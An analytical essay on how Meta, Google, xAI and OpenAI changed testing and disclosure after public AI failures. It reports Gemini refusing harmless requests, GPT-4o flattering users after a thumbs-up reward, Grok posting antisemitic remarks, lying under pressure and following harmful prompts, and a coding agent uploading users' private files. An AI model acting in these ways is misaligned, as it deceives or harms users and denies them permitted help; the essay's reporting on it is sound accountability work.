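OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica, so any later change at Meta could be a response to the failure, to OpenAI's success or to both. Carpenter (2023) wrote in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* that it was "no coincidence" that Meta had said little about adding generative AI to its apps after two bad receptions. That is plausible for those first months, but Meta did not stay quiet for long.

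Of Meta's later changes, the lack of a public demo for LLaMA is the most likely to have been caused by Galactica's failure. The change came within months, and the public demo was what had gone wrong with Galactica. Meta had also released demos for both BlenderBot and Galactica. The guide to responsible use is another good candidate, because Pineau herself connected it with Galactica.

Competition explains the release of Llama 2 much better than LeCun's argument does. Meta's reputation was about as fragile in July 2023 as it had been the previous November, so his argument can't explain why the company became bolder. But Meta now had more to gain from taking part. ChatGPT had shown that people would flock to a chatbot that made mistakes, and by June investors and journalists were complaining that Meta lagged behind, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous*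 (2023). A mistake was also likely to do less damage, because hallucinations were no longer news. The leak of LLaMA may also have encouraged the release by making Meta's restrictions look pointless.

Competition is a more likely cause of the missing Llama 4 report and the closed weights of Muse Spark than Galactica is, although nobody outside Meta has proof. Both came more than two years after Galactica's withdrawal, and Meta published full papers and released open weights several times in between. A company that is behind and has no model to sell loses little by giving one away, and may weaken its rivals. Once it hopes to lead, it has more reason to keep its methods and weights secret. Competition could therefore explain why Meta became more open in 2023 and more secretive later.

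Competition with OpenAI may have contributed to Galactica's failure. Taylor told Lambert that his team could have waited for OpenAI and then released something more open, an approach that later worked for LLaMA. But the eight of them wanted to be first and thought a premature demo was the fastest way to catch up with OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 people.

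## What did Google change after the Bard, Gemini image and AI Overviews mistakes?

Google repaired many of the faults that had embarrassed it and withheld one feature from most users for up to a year. It also promised better testing before future launches, but whether it kept that promise is much harder to check. Three months after the promise, AI Overviews displayed advice to put glue on pizza.

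### The chatbot Google held back

Google was cautious about chatbots before any of these mistakes. By 2022 it had a conversational language model called LaMDA but hadn't released it as a public product. After ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked at a company-wide meeting whether this had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reported that executives also warned staff that releasing such models too quickly could damage the brand. Fear of a public failure can therefore lead a developer to withhold a model before anything has gone wrong.

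Dean conceded at the same meeting that chatbots met a real need, 9to5Google (2022) reported. By then, Google could no longer wait indefinitely. It declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, according to Fortune (2026), and presented its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

### The telescope error

In an advertisement on Twitter, someone asked Bard what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such pictures in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope's launch (Fortune, 2023).

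Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made an error in an ad. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) linked the loss to the error. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) also attributed it to a disappointing company event that made investors worry about losing ground to Microsoft. Investors who feared more mistakes would want Google to test for longer, but those who feared competition from Microsoft would want it to hurry. The $100 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the error cost, and losing it didn't clearly give Google a reason to be careful.

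Google said the error in Bard's advertisement showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with a group of trusted testers. It could hardly have organised this programme that quickly in response to the error. A year later the chatbot, by then called Gemini, had a "double-check" feature that looked for web pages supporting its answers, which would help with mistakes like the one in the advertisement. Raghavan (2024) mentioned the feature in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an apology for Gemini's image generation, but did not link it to Bard's error.

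### Why Gemini stopped drawing people

In February 2024 Google let Gemini users create pictures of people, but it switched the feature off within three weeks. According to Gizmodo (2024), Gemini had produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse to draw white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search and advertising at Google, gave two causes for Gemini's image mistakes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a football team, but hadn't made exceptions for requests where that was inappropriate. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Both faults came from attempts to avoid giving offence, so more care of the same kind could have made the pictures worse.

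Hetzner (2024) thought the episode might have damaged Google's reputation for neutrality, which is harder to measure than a fall in the share price. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff. According to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*, he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, improved launch processes, and more robust evaluations and red teaming. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, but said he couldn't promise that it would never again produce embarrassing results.

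Some of this became public within two months. Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told staff in April that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming. He also moved some of the teams responsible for safety closer to the people building the models. These steps match the memo well, but his April note presented the wider reorganisation as a way to work faster. An engineer also told Fortune in 2026 that Google usually responds to something that isn't working with "a huge reorg". Google later moved the Gemini chatbot's team into its research laboratory, DeepMind, and Peers, in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, presented the move as helping Google compete with OpenAI.

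The return of the pictures is better evidence, because anyone could see when it happened and who got access:

- August 2024: Paying users could start creating pictures of people in English, using a new model called Imagen 3.
- October 2024: Free users got Imagen 3, but still couldn't create pictures of people.
- February 2025: Free users in the United States began to get pictures of people too.

The August date comes from Google's *New in Gemini*, the October date from 9to5Google (2024), and the last from Ryan, a technology writer. Google had also tried out Imagen 3 in AI Test Kitchen, its site for experiments. MSPoweruser's *With Imagen 3 on Gemini, Google hopes to avoid past mistakes* called this a "soft, quiet launch".

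Google kept a popular feature, generating pictures of people, from its free users for a year while rivals offered it. That is more convincing evidence of care than a memo. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and red teaming, and it barred realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. But the announcement gave no test results, so outsiders couldn't tell how much stricter the testing had become. Starting with paying users also meant fewer people could look for mistakes, although any journalist could buy a subscription.

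### Rocks, glue and more than a dozen fixes

When Raghavan apologised for Gemini in February 2024, he advised people to use Google Search for reliable information on current events. In May, Google put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of Search for everyone in the United States. Soon one of them recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another gave a serious answer to a question about eating rocks.

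Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, said the *AI Overview* that recommended eating rocks had repeated a satirical article, which a geological software company had republished. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious writing on the subject, which Google calls a "data void". The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum. Reid added that many of the worst screenshots, including one about leaving dogs in hot cars, were fake.

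Reid said Google had tested AI Overviews extensively, with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on some real traffic. If so, the mistakes illustrate the evaluation gap, since a sample of typical questions is unlikely to include one that almost nobody asks. The launch processes that Pichai had promised in February either didn't cover AI Overviews or weren't enough, and Reid's post doesn't mention those processes.

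Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, reported more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews. She said Google had become better at detecting nonsensical questions, used less satire, and relied less on posts by ordinary users where these could mislead. It had also stopped showing AI Overviews for some searches where they weren't helping, and tightened the rules for showing them on health searches.

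Neither of Reid's two claims about the quality of AI Overviews shows how often they were wrong. She said they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page, but gave no figure for either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found that the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases where they appeared on the same page. They could still be equally accurate overall, but a parent reading both might not know which to believe. Reid also said AI Overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million different searches. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, and an answer can be wrong without breaking them.

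### Did Google show fewer AI Overviews?

BrightEdge, a company that helps websites appear in search results, tracked how often Google showed AI Overviews. Goodwin, in *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries*, reported in June 2024 that the share had fallen from 84% to below 15%. That comparison exaggerates the cut because the 84% came from an earlier opt-in trial and included answers that users had to click to see. 9to5Google (2024) put the share at roughly 40–50% at the wide launch. Peters, in *Google’s AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found*, reported that BrightEdge then recorded a further fall during June, from 11% to 7%, though Google criticised BrightEdge's methods.

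The decline in AI Overviews seems to have begun before the mistakes, though the embarrassment may have sped it up. 9to5Google (2024) noted on 19 May, before the ridicule spread, that they were rarer than in the trial. BrightEdge dated the start to April, according to *Google Silently Reduces AI Overviews In Search From 84% to 15%*, an article by the marketing agency uSERP. Google also cut them least where a wrong answer could do most harm. Between January and the early summer, the share of searches showing them fell from 30% to under 1% for travel, but only from 76% to 63% for health.

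The evidence is better for one of Reid's specific fixes. In June, AI Overviews cited the discussion site Reddit 86% less often and the question-and-answer site Quora almost 100% less often, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. AI Overviews appeared only about a third less often that month, which is too small a decline to explain the drop in citations. The change came within weeks of the glue answer and affected the kind of source that had caused it, so it is the clearest case of a promise that outsiders could confirm. But the change didn't last. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reported that Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth in tests in late 2025 and early 2026.

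Google also resumed expanding AI Overviews, announcing six more countries later in 2024 in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. By 2025 the feature had reached 229 countries, up from seven the year before, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

| When | Kind of search | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of June 2024 | Searches tracked by BrightEdge | 11% | Search Engine Land |
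| End of June 2024 | Searches tracked by BrightEdge | 7% | Search Engine Land |
| March 2025 | All searches in Pew's study | 18% | Fortune |
| March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| March–April 2026 | Trending searches worded as questions | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Detailed health questions | 96.4% | Agnoli and colleagues |

The rows don't form a trend, because the results depend heavily on the kind of search. For example, half of the trending searches were about sport. But the last row shows that by 2026 Google was willing to answer almost any detailed medical question this way.

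### Are the answers more accurate now?

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google had switched the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the tests, so the improvement probably came more from the better model than from the 2024 fixes. There is no matching test from May 2024, so nobody can tell from these figures whether those fixes made AI Overviews more accurate.

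The answers also became harder to check. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Google objected that the questions came from a flawed test built by OpenAI and didn't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on Google's corrected version of the test. That reply addresses the test's flaws but not whether its questions resemble real searches.

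Tests with other questions gave different results. Xu and colleagues found that the linked pages did not support 11% of the claims in answers to trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used longer medical questions. For many of these, doctors had listed false or harmful claims that a good answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. AI Overviews did much better in emergencies, referring people to care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time. An AI system did the marking in both studies, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

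The weakness behind the rocks answer also remains. Google says in its guide to AI Overviews that it has taken steps to limit them where there is little good information. Yet the BBC's Thomas Germain published a blog post saying he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. A Google spokesperson said most such examples were searches that people wouldn't really make, and Reid had said something similar about the rocks. That is a fair defence for hot dogs, but a dishonest business could get Google to recommend it in the same way.

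### How much could outsiders see?

Google didn't hide these products after they failed, and it published fairly detailed explanations for two of the three mistakes. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway, because anyone can search Google and post a screenshot. The company can't make flaws in AI Overviews much less visible without showing fewer overviews.

Google does keep outsiders from seeing how AI Overviews works. Xu and colleagues note that Google doesn't publish the rules that decide when an AI Overview appears, and Oumi had to use special software to get past Google's defences against automated searches. Neither obstacle is clearly a reaction to the mistakes, and the defences also protect Google from spam and abuse. Later signs of secrecy, such as the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing research, came about a year after the AI Overviews mistakes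 and didn't concern the features that had failed.

Pichai's new launch requirements are the hardest of Google's changes to judge. He mentioned them in half a sentence of his April note and didn't explain what a product must pass. They may have prevented several embarrassing launches since then, but outsiders can count only the embarrassing launches that still happened.

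## Why did xAI publish Grok's instructions, and did the openness last?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the instructions it gives its chatbot Grok after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. No other developer has so clearly answered a public failure with disclosure. The openness lasted about six months. xAI last updated its public collection of instructions in November 2025, and it has released at least three more models since then.

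### The "white genocide" replies

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. It might specify what tone to use or which requests to refuse. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so one person can alter a chatbot's replies to everyone within minutes.

At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement reprinted by IT-Online. xAI didn't name the person responsible. Gizmodo wrote in *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* that the explanation mostly raised more questions.

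xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, since whoever made this change had got around the existing one. A new team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

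xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as The Decoder (2025) noted. In a post that is no longer online, apparently about the February change, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company deliberately didn't hide its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Curious users could therefore already ask Grok for its prompt. Publishing it made this easier and, at least in principle, created a public record of every change.

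The failure almost certainly caused the publication. xAI announced it within two days of the failure, and Grok's instructions were what had gone wrong. Publishing prompts also wasn't standard in the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but xAI went further in one respect by including the text it adds to API requests.

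### What a system prompt can and can't show

If a company tells its chatbot to favour a political view, anyone who reads the real prompt can see it. But a prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training, from the original data or later fine-tuning. It also leaves out filters, which are separate programs that block some requests. xAI uses filters for subjects such as biological weapons and child sexual abuse. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, because a company can edit the real one without updating the public copy.

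xAI's prompts were unusually informative because the company relied on them so heavily. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) calls instructions in the system prompt the "primary safeguard" against habits such as lying and political bias. xAI also found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included its refusal policy. A company that works this way can fix a fault quickly, but one bad line can do a lot of damage.

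### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and ran experiments on the prompt to find the lines responsible. It blamed three: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone of a post, and an instruction to reply like a human. xAI said these lines led Grok to join in when a thread was hateful.

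Outsiders had already used the published prompts to look for the cause. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, picked out two passages as his best guess, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then blamed different lines, including one about offending people that had never appeared in the published prompts. The public collection was therefore incomplete when it was first seriously tested, and it may have led people to look in the wrong place. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison criticised xAI for updating the collection by hand and urged it to automate the process.

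The July posts also cast doubt on the review xAI had promised in May, because either a reviewer approved the three lines or nobody reviewed them.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, thought it was credulous to blame the system prompt, since a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models talk like Nazis. If he was right, the main cause was how xAI had trained or tested Grok, which publishing prompts can't reveal. xAI's explanation could then be accurate but incomplete.

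The published prompts were more useful a week later. Users had noticed that the new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's views before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. They could see this from its searches, without the prompt. xAI said Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk thought. The company changed the prompts and published the edits, and Willison found a new line telling Grok to answer from "independent analysis" instead.

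Outsiders could use the published instructions to see how xAI had tried to fix a fault, but there is no clear case of anyone using them to find a fault's cause.

### The missing system card

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts began. Musk and his team didn't mention them during the hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025), although Musk had said separately that Grok was "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix it.

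xAI also launched the model without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, called this "reckless", as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But xAI hadn't published the results, even though it had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

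The card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, but that is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. Marks had reasonably wondered whether the tests would show a need for more safeguards. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of solving virology laboratory problems, while human experts averaged 22%. xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, but the card gives no date for them, so it is unclear whether they were all in place at launch.

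European law may have had more to do with the card than the criticism did. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August, and the card covers the versions available to customers "including in the EU".

The card doesn't discuss the antisemitic posts. Its most relevant test measures political bias. xAI asked Grok mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model scored the difference in tone between the two answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), and Grok 4 averaged 0.36. The cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 don't report this test, although political answers had caused most of Grok's public failures.

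| | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection against lying | System prompt | Training | Training |
| Lied under pressure | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Swayed by a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Political bias score | 0.36 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Card links to the published prompts | Yes | No | No |

The ranges cover two versions of the same model, and the comparison is rough because xAI changed some of the tests. The first row is the most relevant to the published prompts. As xAI relied more on training to control Grok's behaviour, outsiders would have learned less from the prompts even if the company had kept them up to date.

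The later cards do admit some embarrassing facts. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusal results for English requests only, when the test was supposed to cover six languages. Grok 4's near-perfect refusal scores therefore came from a narrower test than readers thought. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model follows system prompts more faithfully, including harmful ones, which is awkward for xAI because it had blamed its worst failure on a bad prompt. When the prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of the tests in which it acted as an agent, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

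xAI also published its cards sooner for a while. The card for Grok 4 Fast is dated 19 September 2025, a day before Willison wrote about the model's release. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, claimed that Grok 4.5 launched without a card in July 2026. That report is weak evidence, and xAI did publish a card for the model at some point, so at worst the card was late again.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

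Early in 2026, people used Grok on X to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. xAI restricted the image tool, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

The published prompts were of little use here. xAI hadn't updated them since November, and a chatbot's instructions reveal little about what pictures an image model will produce. Test results would have been more informative, but xAI's April card for Grok 4.20 reported none for images, though it mentioned that users could create pictures through Grok. xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section on child safety, but that model produces only text. After the images, xAI limited what users could do, but it doesn't seem to have offered the kind of disclosure it had promised after the "white genocide" replies.

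### The published prompts in late 2026

In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that Grok's prompts had last been updated on 18 November 2025, although three other projects there had been updated that September. Outsiders had accepted the company's invitation to comment on the prompts, and 66 issues and 27 proposed changes were still open.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's published prompts covered Grok 3, Grok 4 on the web and on X, the bot that replies to posts, a feature that explains posts, and the text added to API requests. Those prompts are very unlikely to match what xAI uses now, because xAI would have to have changed nothing in ten months of new models. Grok 4.20, which reached the public through xAI's apps in 2026, can run as several agents at once, each with its own instructions.

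Nobody seems to have systematically compared the whole collection of published prompts with the prompts in use. Outsiders can ask Grok for its prompt, but they can't be sure the answer is complete. In July 2025, a user reported that the most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault, but that it was impossible to tell.

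By April 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the system prompts of its chat products. He didn't mention xAI. He may have judged that xAI's published prompts no longer counted, or forgotten about them.

### Openness or damage control?

xAI published Grok's prompts when most of its rivals kept theirs private, and after the Grok 4 problems it used them to show what it had changed. But it promised this openness during a scandal, left out a line that mattered in the next one, and stopped updating the prompts without fixing either weakness.

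Prompts were also the easiest thing for xAI to disclose, because they are short and users could already extract many of them. Publishing them suited the company's explanation too. If one unauthorised line caused the trouble, publishing the lines seems the natural remedy, and fewer people will ask how xAI trained the model. Test results take longer to prepare and may expose faults that take time to fix. Hendrycks's reply suggests that xAI had at least some results when it launched Grok 4 and chose not to publish them. A company can disclose only the parts that are easiest to share, whereas the earlier worked example treated openness as a single choice.

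It is less clear why xAI stopped. Its promise carried no penalty for letting the collection lapse, and few people noticed. Its business had also changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as the company's first release since going public, and said xAI was pitching it more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot. A company with that aim has less reason to reassure people who chat with Grok on X.

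xAI still has reason to reassure programmers, and in July 2026 it did so in much the same way. Users of its coding agent, Grok Build, discovered that running the program in a folder could upload everything in that folder to xAI. One person said it had uploaded their password database, documents and photos. xAI turned the feature off, promised to delete the data and, within days, published the agent's entire code, including its system prompts. Willison assumed that xAI was trying to win back trust. The code let outsiders confirm that the upload function no longer worked, a stronger check than the published prompts had ever allowed on Grok. But xAI released the code all at once, without the history of earlier changes, so outsiders couldn't see how the function had come to be added.

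## Are new models tested and documented more fully than before?

Only some new models are tested and documented more fully than before. In the spring of 2025, Google released its most capable model three weeks before it published a document about the model's safety, and OpenAI released a model without one. People who tested OpenAI's models complained that they had days for work that had once taken months. Competition explains these lapses better than fear of embarrassment does. OpenAI did promise that spring, after a public failure, to announce even small changes to ChatGPT, but it has only partly kept that promise.

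### What developers had promised

In July 2023, Google and other leading developers promised the White House they would publish a report, in practice a system card, on each major new model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the reports were to cover dangerous capabilities, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies also had to involve independent experts in their red teaming.

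The pledge applied to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models". The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those released models, which suggests that "currently" means July 2023. On that reading, the pledge covered almost every important model of 2025. If "currently" instead means the day of each launch, a developer owes a report only for a model more powerful than any already released.

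According to the UK government, 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also promised to be open about how they tested for safety, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed to share the more sensitive details with their home governments and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing risks.

Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that Google's delay in publishing a model card matters even if it broke no promise, because for weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested its new model for dangers. Some people argue that the White House pledge never required a card to appear at the same time as the model.

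### Previews and models that aren't "frontier"

That model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025. Transformer complained that Google's announcement praised the model's abilities but didn't mention safety. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The card appeared on 16 April, and Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google also wouldn't tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute.

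In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge. The activist group PauseAI published their letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google had called the model a "preview", and the label affected which documents were due. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and the next would come after the 2.5 series was generally available. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a preview may change before the final release and a long report on it would soon be out of date. But anyone could use this preview, and a dangerous answer does the same harm whatever the developer calls the model. A public preview gives the developer most of the benefits of a launch while delaying the detailed report.

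In April 2025, OpenAI used a different label to justify releasing GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, without a system card. It said the model wasn't "frontier", meaning one of the most advanced. When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would concentrate its safety testing on models more powerful than the industry's current best, which matches the second reading of the White House pledge.

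The distinction makes sense for the worst dangers, since a model that can do little new is unlikely to help anyone build a new weapon, but it makes less sense for ordinary faults. SplxAI, which sells red teaming, gave GPT-4.1 the instructions it had written for a financial-advice chatbot running on the older GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic or allow deliberate misuse. New instructions that followed OpenAI's advice worked better, but they took SplxAI four to five hours to write. Many businesses would have reused their old instructions, and a system card could have warned them that this was risky.

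Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but thought OpenAI should at least say clearly that it had dropped an earlier commitment.

OpenAI published some results a month later on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 at resisting people who tried to talk it out of its rules, but only 0.23 on a set of attacks devised by academics.

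### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but by then sometimes got less than a week with a new model, which one tester called "reckless".

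OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating its tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports his reply and two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by giving models extra training in dangerous subjects, such as biology, but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. It also tested intermediate versions of a model instead of the one it released, though it said the two were nearly identical.

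Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because software can now do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But the Financial Times' sources also complained of fewer resources and less thorough work, which automation doesn't explain. Even staff could find it hard to judge a company's safety work. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether it had done it.

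The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute likewise told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. Politics had also changed since the companies made their 2023 promises to President Biden, as the Trump administration had rescinded his executive order on AI. Nobody in these accounts suggests that OpenAI shortened its tests, or that Google delayed its model card, for fear of another embarrassment.

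### The GPT-4o promise

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI had a public failure. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described the update as improving the model's memory and its ability to solve scientific problems.

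OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version of the model the next day. On 2 May it published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers fine-tune a chatbot by rewarding the answers they want, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

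More testing time might not have helped, because OpenAI already had a warning. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but the model had done well in the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the figures looked good. It also promised to announce every update to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to list the known limitations. The failure almost certainly caused these promises, because they came within a week of the withdrawal and addressed exactly what had gone wrong. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announces its updates, because it keeps a public list of changes, but the promises about testing and blocking launches are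 hard for them to check.

| Change | Did OpenAI's notes announce it promptly? | Did they list weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: GPT-4o becomes better at knowing when to draw a picture | Yes | No |
| June 2025: new version of the o4-mini model | No, they mention it only when OpenAI withdraws it | Yes, a rise in flagged content |
| June 2025: more natural voice for ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, including stray sounds that resemble advertisements |
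| January 2026: GPT-5.2 spends less time thinking | No, the entry is dated 4 February | Yes, one setting was too low by mistake |
| March 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasing phrases | Yes | No |
| May 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant becomes easier to read | Yes | No |

OpenAI now announces changes as slight as a different tone of voice, which it hadn't done properly before the failure, but it seldom says what might be wrong with them. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it announced six updates to the style or behaviour of its everyday chat models, and none of the entries lists a known behavioural weakness. The worst lapse was over the January change, when users who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for 25 days before OpenAI explained why in its notes.

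In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing a system that switches conversations to a stricter model when they turn to sensitive or emotional subjects. The company had described the idea in a blog post as a safeguard for people in acute distress, but The Decoder reported that the system also switched models after harmless personal remarks and didn't notify users. After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) and said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The measure was both careful and secretive, since it protected vulnerable people by changing the product without their knowledge.

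OpenAI now gives users more warning before it removes a model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how this took users by surprise. OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back, and in January 2026 it gave users 15 days' notice before removing it again. In May it gave 90 days' notice for another model, o3.

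### From GPT-4 to the cards of 2026

Outside organisations tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. For GPT-5, in August 2025, their tests covered much more, including deception, hacking, laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods. Some testers used versions without safeguards, and others read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these arrangements, under which the company must approve what the testers publish. Their work is therefore better evidence of care than of openness.

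A comparison of single launches can give almost any answer, because the way a developer classifies a launch can matter more than the year. Testing by outsiders seems to have got worse between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and SplxAI tested it only afterwards. Disclosure then seems to have improved by April 2026, when xAI's card for Grok 4.20 gave many figures and some unfavorable results. Most of the apparent decline disappears if the comparison uses GPT-5, released only four months after GPT-4.1, instead of GPT-4.1.

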